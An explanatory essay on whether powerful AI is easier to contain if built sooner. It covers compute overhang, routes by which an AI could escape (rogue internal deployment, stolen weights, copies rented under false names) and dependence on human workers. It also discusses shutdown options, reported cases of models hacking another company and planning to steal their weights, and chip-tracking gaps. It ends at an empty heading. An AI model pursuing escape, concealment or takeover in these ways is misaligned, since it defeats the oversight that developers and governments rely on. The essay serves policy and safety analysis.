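# Whether powerful AI is easier to contain if it is built sooner

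## What does it mean to say that AI is easier to contain if built sooner?

People who worry about the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about timing. Some argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it should come early, while the chips that run it are scarce and people still run the power stations and factories and do the repairs it depends on. An AI that escaped its developers' control would then have few machines to run on and could not last long without human help. Opponents answer that there may already be enough machines for an escaped AI to run on, or that researchers need the extra years to make AI controllable at all. "Powerful AI" in this debate mostly means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) defines as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

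### Training, running and confining a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights. During training, developers feed the network huge numbers of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in its output. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Post-training then refines the model for particular uses and takes less computation.

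Running the finished model, called inference, takes much less processing power, or "compute", than training it. The operator loads the weights onto chips, which calculate a response to each input. A commenter on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that works on AI forecasting, guessed that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 GPUs to train and takes about eight to run. The argument depends only on the rough size of that gap.

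Containment means keeping an AI system, its copies and its effects within limits that its developers or governments can enforce, including the ability to shut it down. Containment can fail without disaster, for example if a copy escapes to a rented server and the hosting company deletes it the same afternoon. The Safety Report reserves the phrase "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the same definition and builds its framework for responding to incidents on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". Much of the timing argument concerns that difference, because scarce hardware may do little to prevent an escape but could affect whether anyone can reverse it.

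A copy of a model can run wherever a person or program combines its weights with enough suitable hardware, so developers can count on confining a model only where they control both its weights and the machines able to run it. Weights are easy to copy. A model with 70 billion of them, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Some developers also release their weights on purpose. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall such a model after release, and that users can get around its safeguards by training it further. Hardware is then the only thing left to control, but it has many owners and its supply is growing. Keeping the weights inside the developer's own data centre isn't enough either, because the chips to run them are there too. A system that gained control of some of those machines could run unsupervised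 without any file leaving the building.

### Three versions of the claim

In its simplest version, the claim is that an escaped AI would have fewer places to run if it were built sooner. If a capable model needs a large cluster of the newest chips, few sites in the world can host an escaped copy, and the owners of those sites have a fair chance of noticing. As chips improve and programmers learn to do the same work with fewer of them, the number of possible hosts grows. A commenter in the online discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* argued that after a ten-year delay AGI could probably run on a small cluster or even a laptop, whereas on present machines it would take "massive and noticeable amounts of compute", if it could run at all. Containment would then be harder because a government can inspect large data centres but not every laptop.

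Another version of the claim is about how far an AI can expand once one copy is running. If plenty of suitable hardware is idle or can switch tasks, one copy can become thousands, or the same copy can run faster. Thousands of copies can search for more machines, earn money or improve their own software in parallel. If the first powerful AI takes up most of the world's suitable hardware, that expansion has to wait for new chips. Spare capacity is separate from the number of places where an AI can run. If the world had fifty giant data centres, each able to run 100,000 copies, an escaped model would have few places to go but room for five million copies.

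The remaining version is about dependence on people. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* ("TAI" is transformative AI) argues that present systems run on electricity from a grid that people operate, so an AI that killed everyone would also cut off its own power. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at the AI evaluation group METR, makes the idea more precise by asking when there will be a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems with enough robots, mines, chip factories and power plants to go on making copies of themselves if every human died. They would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, put up buildings for the chips, power them, and repair all of it indefinitely.

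Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), gives a median of 50 years and less than a 10% chance within 20. They disagree mainly about robots. Cotra suspects that poor control software holds humanoid robots back more than poor bodies do, and AI companies are good at improving software. Lee doubts the bodies too, especially the hands, and he expects durability problems and repair costs to slow everything down. He cites a company whose sidewalk delivery robots worked well six years earlier but still are not everywhere. He adds that much of the knowledge that keeps a chip factory running has never been written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it will be profitable.

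An AI's dependence on human labour is a weaker protection than it sounds. Cotra acknowledges that AI systems might manipulate or coerce people into building what they need, and might take over the world while people still carry out key physical tasks. Lee accepts that an AI could in principle run a society through workers wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, although he thinks this would take tens of millions of workers and hopes that people would not put up with it. The need for human labour is therefore a fairly good reason to expect that an early AI could not exterminate us and keep running, but a poorer reason to expect that people could switch it off, because the workers who maintain it would have to know what they are serving and be free to stop.

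### Who has made the argument

Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who were working on the open-source AGI project OpenCog, gave an early version of the argument for building AI sooner in 2012. The last of their nine recommendations for making AGI friendly to people was to develop it "sooner not later". Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg had made a related argument about spare hardware in 2010, but Goertzel and Pitt were concerned more with developers than with escaped copies of an AI. They reasoned that turning the same design into a working system would take longer with current tools than with those available ten years later. Starting early would therefore keep the pace slow and let people revise their theories of machine ethics as they learned. If everyone waited, computing power and infrastructure would build up until developers with little concern for ethics could rush ahead. One of their premises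 was that AGI work was moving too slowly to outrun the ethical thinking about it, but the Safety Report describes nearly the reverse in 2026, with capabilities changing quickly and evidence about their effects taking time to collect.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the argument in a 2023 statement of company strategy, writing that short timelines were more likely to bring a slow "takeoff" because there would be "less of a compute overhang". Takeoff is the passage from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. Altman mentioned the point only briefly, but *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* explains the reasoning in more detail. Its two authors, neither of whom worked at OpenAI, say they do not fully accept its conclusion. The paper argues that a slow takeoff is safer because safety work and regulation can keep up with it. It argues that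 a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early, because fewer companies are involved, AI development takes so much compute that everyone can see who is doing it, and less unused hardware is available for a sudden expansion. It also argues that time during takeoff is more useful than time before it, since researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems and legislators can respond to something they can see.

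The two authors concede that a late and slow takeoff would be better still, if one could count on getting it. The case for building sooner therefore depends on whether delay really makes takeoff faster. One reader objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology and that no company can simply choose it. That seems right, but the authors can accept it, because they claim only that a company's choice of date changes the odds of a slow takeoff.

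Critics have tended to argue against racing to build AI without disputing the claim that scarcer hardware would make it easier to contain. Also in 2023, staff of Conjecture, an AI safety company, listed the arguments for racing that they often heard. One was that AGI should come as soon as possible so that it has less compute for improving itself and taking over the world than it would have ten years later. They rejected racing on the grounds that the race was already well under way and nobody had safety methods that worked. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reaches a similar conclusion. It explains the reasoning that as long as the smartest AIs take up a sizable share of the world's computing power, change comes gradually and people can adapt. It then calls racing suicidal, because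 researchers are too far from knowing how to align an AI, that is, how to make its goals match what people intend.

### Four things that go by the name of overhang

In *Taboo compute overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman reported that when he asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant, he got several different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this definition was useless because, with good enough methods, very little hardware would be enough. He advised people to define the term whenever they use it, or to avoid it. At least four meanings need to be distinguished.

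**Spare hardware on arrival.** In the sense used in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, enough hardware already exists to run many copies of a powerful AI by the time someone develops the software for it. If the world has a million suitable chips, two copies can run if each needs 500,000 chips, and 100,000 can run if each needs ten. If the software instead comes before cheap hardware, the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare for a while.

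**Training surplus.** Since training takes far more compute than running, whoever trains a model already owns the machines to run a great many copies of it. The pseudonymous writer devrandom worked through an example from 2024 in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*. Meta trained a 70-billion-weight model, Llama 3, on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. One such GPU can produce about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second when running the model. If a single copy needs 40 tokens a second to work at a useful speed, the number of copies is

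24,000 × 2,000 ÷ 40 = 1,200,000.

The gap between training cost and running cost tends to widen as models grow. Training cost is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of training data, while the cost of producing one token is roughly proportional to the number of weights alone. Developers usually increase the data along with the model's size, so a model three times as large costs about nine times as much to train and three times as much to run, as the commenter at AI Impacts observed.

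The surplus could be smaller than calculated for two reasons. Developers now get much of their improvement by letting models compute at length before answering, so a useful copy may need far more than 40 tokens a second. Readers of devrandom's post also doubted that a million identical copies would together be much cleverer than one, since they would share the same blind spots. Even so, building AGI sooner does not eliminate the surplus. If the first AGI comes out of a giant training run, the cluster that trained it is available to run copies from the first day. As a reply on the AI Impacts blog describes it, one training run could take the world from nobody having a capability to anyone with the weights being able to run many copies.

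AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates a **pause overhang** with a worldwide ban on AI progress that lasts five years and then ends completely, while chips keep improving. If the largest affordable training run would have doubled in size every year (a round number for illustration), developers could resume with runs 32 times as large as the last ones before the ban. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that a restriction on training compute leads to a rush only if it ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if progress can then catch up to where it would have been. AI arriving late after steady work does not imply such a rush.

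In a **software overhang**, the unused resource is algorithms that people already know about but have not adopted. Suppose a published technique halves the number of chips needed to run one copy of an AI, but no developer uses it. An AI that applied the technique to itself could double its number of copies overnight on the same machines. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post described a related idea, "post-AGI" overhang, which is how much more intelligence the same compute would yield after AI had spent a few rounds improving its own algorithms. Unlike software overhang, this depends on new discoveries, because those algorithms may not exist yet.

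Confusing these can reverse a conclusion. In the discussion of Altman's essay, one reader was puzzled by the claim that short timelines mean less overhang. If AGI came very soon, he pointed out, developers could still greatly increase their spending on compute, which seemed to him a large overhang. The commenter with the laptop example was thinking about how little hardware a copy would need after ten more years of progress. Both can be right, because there could be few computers able to run a copy of an early AGI even if its owner had the money to give it ten times as many chips by the following year.

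### Sooner than what?

"Sooner" is also ambiguous. It usually means an earlier calendar date, but the date alone has little effect on how easy AI is to contain. The puzzled reader illustrated this with two ways of getting AGI in ten years. People could work on it steadily for ten years, or they could stop for ten years and then build it almost at once. The date is the same, but stopping lets hardware accumulate and deprives people of experience with the systems in between.

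The number of places an AI could run and the amount of spare hardware available to it depend on the ratio of the world's suitable compute to the compute one copy needs. That ratio need not rise steadily over time. One reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* noted that chip-making relies on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so a few players could slow it for everyone. If they did, hardware could still be scarce even if AGI arrived years later. Better algorithms raise the ratio by reducing the compute each copy needs, even if nobody makes new chips.

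How long AI depends on people also matters, and that depends on the progress of robots and automated industry. The value of building AI early therefore varies greatly with the forecast for that progress. If Cotra is right, AI would more likely than not be able to do without people after a ten-year delay. If Lee is right, it would probably still need them even after twenty years, so there is little reason to build it early on this account. AI also affects how fast this progress happens. Cotra expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of becoming able to, so AI built early might speed up the arrival of its own robots and shorten the period in which it needs people.

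Building AI sooner is normally worse for safety research, because an AI that arrives before anyone knows how to align or monitor it is a problem however scarce chips are. Defenders of short timelines reply that the most useful safety research becomes possible only when very capable systems exist to study. Some readers of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tried to quantify this tradeoff. One guessed that a pause would add six months now but remove three months later, during takeoff. On those terms, a pause is worthwhile unless a month of takeoff is worth more than two months now. Another reader guessed that it is worth ten, in which case the pause loses the equivalent of thirty months to gain six. Neither offered evidence, and reasonable estimates of what a month of takeoff is worth can support either conclusion.

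## By what routes could an AI escape, and which widen with time?

An AI could escape its developers' control through its own actions or because people let it out. Even if neither happens, another developer may build a similar system and guard it less carefully. Scarce hardware obstructs some of these routes but barely affects others, so the case for building sooner depends on how much of the danger comes from the obstructed routes.

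AI systems have already got past the limits their developers set, though not permanently. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken free of human control and hacked another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) uses the attack as his main example and concludes that AI systems have now broken out of confinement and into other people's computers. He regards full escape as still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

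### How containment fails

Engineers use fault trees to trace an accident back to its possible causes and show which must occur together and which are enough alone. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for a global catastrophe that begins with a "seed" AI, which improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. In their model, the catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold, so preventing any one of them prevents it. Such self-improvement must be possible, someone must build the seed AI, containment must fail, people must fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI must not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it.

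Containment of the resulting superintelligence fails if the developers use none or if the AI gets past what they use. Barrett and Baum suggest that developers might use none because they lack the ability, expect it not to work, or want the AI to win. A breach can come from poor design, an overlooked channel to the outside world, or the AI's influence over the people guarding it. These failures need different remedies. A review board can require a careless developer to adopt containment, but stronger containment doesn't help if a developer has decided not to use any.

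Spare chips appear in a different part of the tree, which deals with takeoff. Abundant hardware, rapidly improving hardware or rapidly improving software could each alone cause a takeoff too fast for people to intervene. Building early mainly helps with the abundance of hardware. Barrett and Baum accept that an earlier seed AI could take off more slowly and be easier to contain, but say it leaves less opportunity to design a safe one. They assigned no probabilities, so the tree doesn't show which effect is larger.

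Their text is also inconsistent about whether a takeoff alone defeats containment. They first join the two failures, a takeoff and a failure to contain a superintelligence, with "or", but then restate the point with "and". A takeoff is enough under the first reading, while under the second people could still contain an AI that had taken off. The second reading fits their definition of containment better, which is stopping a superintelligence from gaining enough advantage to dominate the world.

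Barrett and Baum's tree also omits containment measures that the rest of society might take, such as tracking chips or inspecting data centres. The only containment measures it includes are restrictions built into an AI and the use of some AIs to restrain others. Judging the omitted measures requires a list of the ways an AI could escape.

### The routes and their trends

One route is for AI agents to escape human control while still running in the developer's own data centre. METR defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start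 small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active company investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

That is reassuring about early 2026 but is weak evidence about later models, since METR expected robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies could also redact information and could have withdrawn without public notice. The world's stock of chips hardly affects this route, because the agents already run on the developer's cluster. The risk depends on how capable the agents are compared with the company's monitoring. Building powerful AI later narrows the route only if developers use the time to improve that monitoring.

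Hardware matters most for the escape route in which a copy of the AI runs on outside machines. This route widens as the supply of chips grows and software becomes more efficient, and it narrows if governments and cloud companies know where the chips are and who is using them. The argument for building sooner applies best to this route.

People could steal or leak a model's weights without any misbehaviour by the AI. Opportunities to do so increase as more companies and employees have access to the weights, though better security reduces them. A thief needs hardware to run the model, so a shortage of hardware would stop some thieves, but it would do less to stop a government with its own large data centres.

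Deliberate release involves no breach and belongs with the cases in which developers use no containment. It takes only one willing developer, so this route widens as more developers become able to build powerful models. Nobody can recall a released model, so the number in circulation also grows. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, from the US policy research organisation RAND, warns that problems in open models are harder to detect because people can use and modify them with little oversight.

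A state or company might also shelter an AI because it profits from the system or hopes for a military advantage. If powerful AI needs a very large cluster, few organisations can offer shelter, but those few are among the hardest to overrule. A government that wants to keep an AI running in its own data centre can refuse to switch it off.

Containing one AI does not stop others from reinventing it. If a small company could build a dangerous AI on cheap hardware by 2040, it could do so whether the first such AI appeared in 2027 or in 2039. An earlier start helps only if people use the extra time to prepare, and it may encourage imitators by proving that such an AI is possible. Barrett and Baum acknowledge that review boards are a limited remedy, because a board in one country may have no power over projects in another and may overlook secret ones. They also describe a more hopeful possibility,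 in which the first AIs prevent later ones from gaining control. That would favour building early, but only if the first AIs were safe and willing to stop the later ones.

| Route | What widens it | What narrows it | Likely effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue deployment on the developer's machines | More capable agents with more access | Better monitoring | Depends on which improves faster |
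| Copy on outside hardware | More suitable machines; fewer chips per copy | Tracking of chips and cloud customers | Wider, unless tracking covers most chips |
| Theft or leak by people | More companies and staff holding weights | Better security | Uncertain |
| Deliberate release | More capable developers | Legal limits or restraint by developers | Wider |
| Shelter by a state or company | More owners of large data centres | Inspection and international agreements | Probably wider |
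| Reinvention by another developer | Spread of methods; cheaper compute | Limits on training | Wider |

Most of the table supports the worry about delay, although the last column is a judgement, not a measurement, and assumes that governments do not act. Two of the routes, release and reinvention, widen mainly because more developers become capable, and building the first system sooner doesn't prevent that.

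Closing one route leaves the others open. Suppose each of the six carries a 5% chance of an escape in a given year, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one escape is then 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Closing one route completely reduces this to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Real routes are not independent. Good security obstructs both human thieves and an AI trying to copy itself, so one measure can narrow two routes. But a government that fails to steal a model may spend more on building its own, widening another route.

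### Electricity, chips and repairs

Whatever route it takes, an escaped AI depends on people for electricity, repairs and, over years, replacement chips. Electricity may be the easiest of these to get while the economy is functioning, because a power company will supply a paying customer without knowing what the computers are doing. All of them become harder to get if the AI damages the economy that supplies them.

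A shortage of new chips would not immediately stop AI systems from expanding. Cotra points out that they could at first make their code more efficient or train smaller versions of themselves. Eventually they would run out of such improvements and need more machines.

The number of people an AI population needs may matter more than the date when it needs none. In the debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and said she would like someone to map the whole production chain and count them. She thinks it matters a great deal whether the number is a million or a thousand, because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to sustain the AIs. On that view, most of the protection that AI's dependence on people provides disappears well before AI becomes fully self-sufficient.

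Lee doubts that the number will fall so far. The work is spread around the world, and if a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do what the machines cannot. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire people for the rest and then expand the whole operation. If machines took over 99% of the work of ten million people, 100,000 would remain, but a hundredfold expansion would bring back all ten million jobs. This is a good reason to expect people to keep their jobs, but a weaker reason to expect an escaped AI to need so many workers, because the AI could manage with a much smaller industry than the one that serves the world's customers.

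Robots would loosen the constraint gradually. Cotra puts current production of humanoid robots at thousands or tens of thousands, and asked Lee whether a clear trend of annual doubling would justify extrapolation. Starting from 10,000 a year, production would reach about ten million a year after ten years, and some twenty million robots would have been built in total. That is roughly the number of workers in her guess, so her forecast of a decade does not require an extraordinary growth rate, though it does require the robots to be useful and to last. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs follow predictable curves once production is growing, but said that repairability may not. He expects ten to twenty years between a prototype with all the relevant human abilities and 100 million or more affordable robots.

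Automated chip factories would end AI's dependence on the unwritten knowledge of chip workers. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, even with the industry's machines and textbooks. An early AI that lost those workers would be in a similar position, unless it had already learned their jobs. Cotra also raises the possibility that very capable AI could bypass robots and conventional factories by developing small self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Nobody can put a useful date on it, so AI's dependence on people is less secure than it would seem from robot production figures alone.

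People could deliberately keep AI dependent on human workers. Cotra notes that even an AI able to run power stations would struggle if humans were still running them all and suddenly died. She expects companies to automate anyway because it will be faster and cheaper. If governments did reserve certain jobs for people, the protection would depend less on how early AI arrived.

### Do physical limits rule out a fast takeover?

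Some sceptics think these constraints are strong enough to prevent a rapid takeover. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, technology leaders and others. Two speakers argued that society would have time to notice and respond to self-improving AI, because it needs huge, specialised computing infrastructure that takes years to build, and because physical and network limits prevent it from spreading quickly. Another speaker argued that superintelligence will probably arrive before AI can maintain itself, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out while some humans survived. Ten speakers argued instead that self-improving AI would escape human control. These counts don't measure how good the arguments are.

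The infrastructure argument is a stronger reason to think self-improvement might be slow than to think escape would be. An escaped copy needs only enough compute to run, and it can use data centres that already exist. The argument also gets weaker every year, because companies are building the infrastructure now. It is therefore a better argument for building powerful AI sooner than for being unconcerned in general.

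Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, was sceptical that AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, which Common Dreams (2025) republished, he listed four things an AI would need to do. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, control physical systems such as nuclear weapons or chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and survive without human support. His team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. An AI built before robots can replace workers would lack at least the ability to survive without human support.

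Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI would have no need to hurry. If people had permanently lost control, it could wait until it no longer needed them. The argument seems right under that condition. An AI's dependence on human labour gives people time, but the time is valuable only if they can still use it to regain control. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue more generally that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Few would dispute this, but an AI could still cause a catastrophe within those limits.

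### Could people switch it off or shut it out?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that people would turn a dangerous AI off in time. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that companies are reluctant to turn off systems that earn money. Companies have already seen models planning to steal their own weights, and dismissed each case as incompetence or a product of the test. They add that a smarter AI would hide its intentions until it had escaped. By then it might have found refuge in a rogue state's data centre, or be running smaller, more efficient copies of itself on stolen computers.

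Scarce hardware helps only with the last steps of that scenario. A rogue state may own too few chips to host an early model, and the model may not shrink enough to run on ordinary computers. But people would be just as reluctant to switch off a profitable system, and perhaps more so if it were the only AI of its kind.

In an online forum discussion of whether AI agents could support themselves outside a lab, one participant argued that rogue systems of roughly human ability might be very hard to eliminate, as insurgencies and hacker networks have been. But he thought the world could deny them most of the supply of GPUs, and did not expect them to get even 5%. He also thought their position would worsen as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips more carefully. Another participant added that such an operation would become easier to find as it grew.

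Delay can affect a rogue AI's ability to survive and its ability to grow differently. Suppose rogue systems hold enough chips to run 1,000 copies, which is 1% of the world's capacity. If capacity grows tenfold and every new chip is out of their reach, their share falls to 0.1%. If better software meanwhile halves the chips each copy needs, they can run 2,000 copies. They would be weaker relative to everyone else but could do more in absolute terms. Tracking new chips is therefore a good defence against an AI that has to outcompete the leading companies, but a poorer one against an AI that could do serious harm with a few thousand copies.

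Two participants in the same discussion disagreed about how rogue agents would affect a general slowdown. One thought the agents could not keep up with the leading labs unless the labs slowed down a great deal, and that a world able to agree on such a slowdown could also agree to restrict the agents. The other thought that eliminating the agents might be considerably harder than slowing the labs, and guessed that having powerful AIs at large would make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. Neither had data, but making a slowdown less likely to work is a real harm of an early escape, even if the escaped AIs never threaten to take over.

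Shutting an AI out also requires people to notice it and agree on what they are facing. RAND warns that containment may be ineffective if a system gains significant resources before anyone detects the risk, and finds no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. In an exercise for RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible, because the answer would shape the international response.

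The options for countering an AI that has already spread around the world look poor. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. One is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. A single detonation would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take around 150. The result would be uncertain, because a windowless building with metal siding can reduce the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be well shielded. The attack would also cripple the power grids that people need, and other nuclear states could mistake it for a first strike.

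Shutting down the internet would hinder an AI's spread and coordination, but Vermeer considers it unlikely to be fully effective because the network has so many alternative paths. A shutdown would also disrupt essential services. Specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue system would be more selective, but they remain speculative and could themselves get out of control. He concludes that no existing technical tool is likely to be reliable against an AI that has spread globally, so governments should concentrate on prevention and advance planning.

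That conclusion applies less to the early AI that advocates of building sooner have in mind. Vermeer assumes a system that is, or is likely to become, globally distributed and that might function without human maintainers. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating networks or cutting power to particular data centres, which are the natural response to an AI that can run in only a few large, known places. These measures would work only where a government has authority over the site or can persuade whoever does.

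## How much hardware could run an escaped frontier AI?

Cutting the power to a data centre stops an escaped AI only if the AI cannot run anywhere else. The simplest argument for building powerful AI sooner assumes that an early system would need more chips than it could get elsewhere.

### How size could trap a model

A computer that runs a model has to keep the weights in fast memory beside the processors, because it reads them again for each token it produces. If the weights do not fit on one chip, the operator splits them across several, and those chips have to exchange intermediate results for every token. Chips in the same rack do this over high-speed links, but computers in different houses have to use the internet, which is much slower.

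Suppose a hacker spreads a model over ten home computers, each of which takes a twentieth of a second to pass its results to the next. Each token then takes half a second, so an agent gets two tokens a second. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, assumes in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that users want at least 35 tokens a second. A network of hijacked home computers is therefore a poor place to run a large model, although the model could still do slow work there. For similar reasons, Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) rates chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by their raw speed.

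If only large clusters can run a dangerous model, governments could register every such cluster. Investigators who traced an attack to a particular model could then ask every operator to block it. Supporters of this idea have guessed in online debates that an AI of human ability would need about 1,000 H100s, and a clearly superhuman one perhaps 2,000 or perhaps 100,000. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and analysts use it as a unit of computing power. Sceptics accept that governments could keep track of every site with 1,000 H100s. They expect tracking to be difficult if 100 are enough, and they think almost any room in a developed country could conceal a machine with ten.

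### What current models need

The companies behind the leading closed models reveal little about their designs, so the best evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI modelled Kimi K2.6, which in May 2026 was the most capable open-weight model on Epoch's index. It has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. An Nvidia GB200 rack links 72 chips and has 13.4 terabytes of memory, or about 186 gigabytes per chip. Three chips can therefore hold the weights, with 58 gigabytes to spare.

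A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Epoch AI puts this at about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens. At that rate, an agent keeping track of 128,000 tokens would need 4.5 gigabytes, so a dozen such agents could share the three chips. The chips can in theory read all the weights about 48 times a second, but Epoch AI's comparison with real tests suggests they would reach about 30% of that. Each agent would then produce about 14 tokens a second, which is slow but usable. Having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check would roughly triple the speed.

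Older chips can hold the model too. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so seven can hold the weights, and a standard server contains eight. At 700 watts each, eight chips draw 5.6 kilowatts, less than many home car chargers, so an electricity bill would not reveal such a server. Memory per chip is also growing quickly. Nvidia's GB300, the successor to the GB200, has about 287 gigabytes, so two could hold the same model.

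The best closed models may be much larger than Kimi K2.6, but at half a byte per weight, a model would need about 27 trillion weights to fill one 72-chip rack. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion. Nvidia had sold about 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks by the end of 2025, so a model would have to be thousands of times larger than Kimi K2.6 or GPT-4 before only a handful of sites could load it.

Hardware needs would more plausibly contain an AI that is dangerous only as a large team. In Epoch AI's idealised model, a GB200 rack can handle about 130 requests of 25,000 tokens at once before further requests slow the others down. A team of 10,000 agents would then need about 77 racks, which is more than a small company could hide. A single copy could still run in many places, and it could wait there or earn money to rent more machines.

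### How many chips exist, and who owns them

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, during the boom that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI also saw some evidence of further slowing, but it was not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

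If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, 60% of all the computing power ever sold will have been sold in the past twelve months, because 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6. If an AI arrived a year earlier, only 40% as much computing power would have been sold by then. This is a point in favour of building sooner, at least for anyone who worries about how far an escaped AI could expand.

The capacity to run agents has grown even faster than raw computing power. In November 2026, Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that it had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for computing power. Running agents depends heavily on how fast chips can move data in and out of memory, and newer chips do this much faster. This pace of growth may not last. In May, Epoch AI expected capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year in the long run for a model of fixed size, because memory speed was improving faster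 than processing speed and processing would eventually become the bottleneck.

A few companies own most of this capacity, which supports the argument that a model's size makes it easier to contain. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Five companies and two governments could therefore monitor a very large share of the world's AI compute.

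The largest data centres are also growing quickly, and Epoch AI finds that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest is now Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. One of China's largest, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives this as 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of nearly 1.2 million H100s.

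That gap matters much more for training the next frontier model than for hiding a copy of the last one. Measured crudely in H100s, Horinger has more than 10,000 times the hardware that one copy of Kimi K2.6 needs. By the Stanford figure, the 29% of world compute outside the five big companies equals about five million H100s. Most compute is also outside the companies that build the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that most of the world's compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

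Concentrated ownership therefore helps only if the owners check what their customers run. A copy of the AI that rented eight chips under a false name would look much like any other customer. Epoch AI expects a chip shortage, which would raise the rent, because demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year. But even at five dollars an hour per H100, eight would cost about $350,000 a year, which many small businesses can afford and a capable AI could perhaps earn.

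Governments also don't know where all the chips are. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, despite export controls that the United States regards as a matter of national security. At $30,000 a chip, that is 100,000 chips. A register of clusters would have to work considerably better than those controls to keep an escaped model from getting the few chips it needs.

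### How fast the need for chips falls

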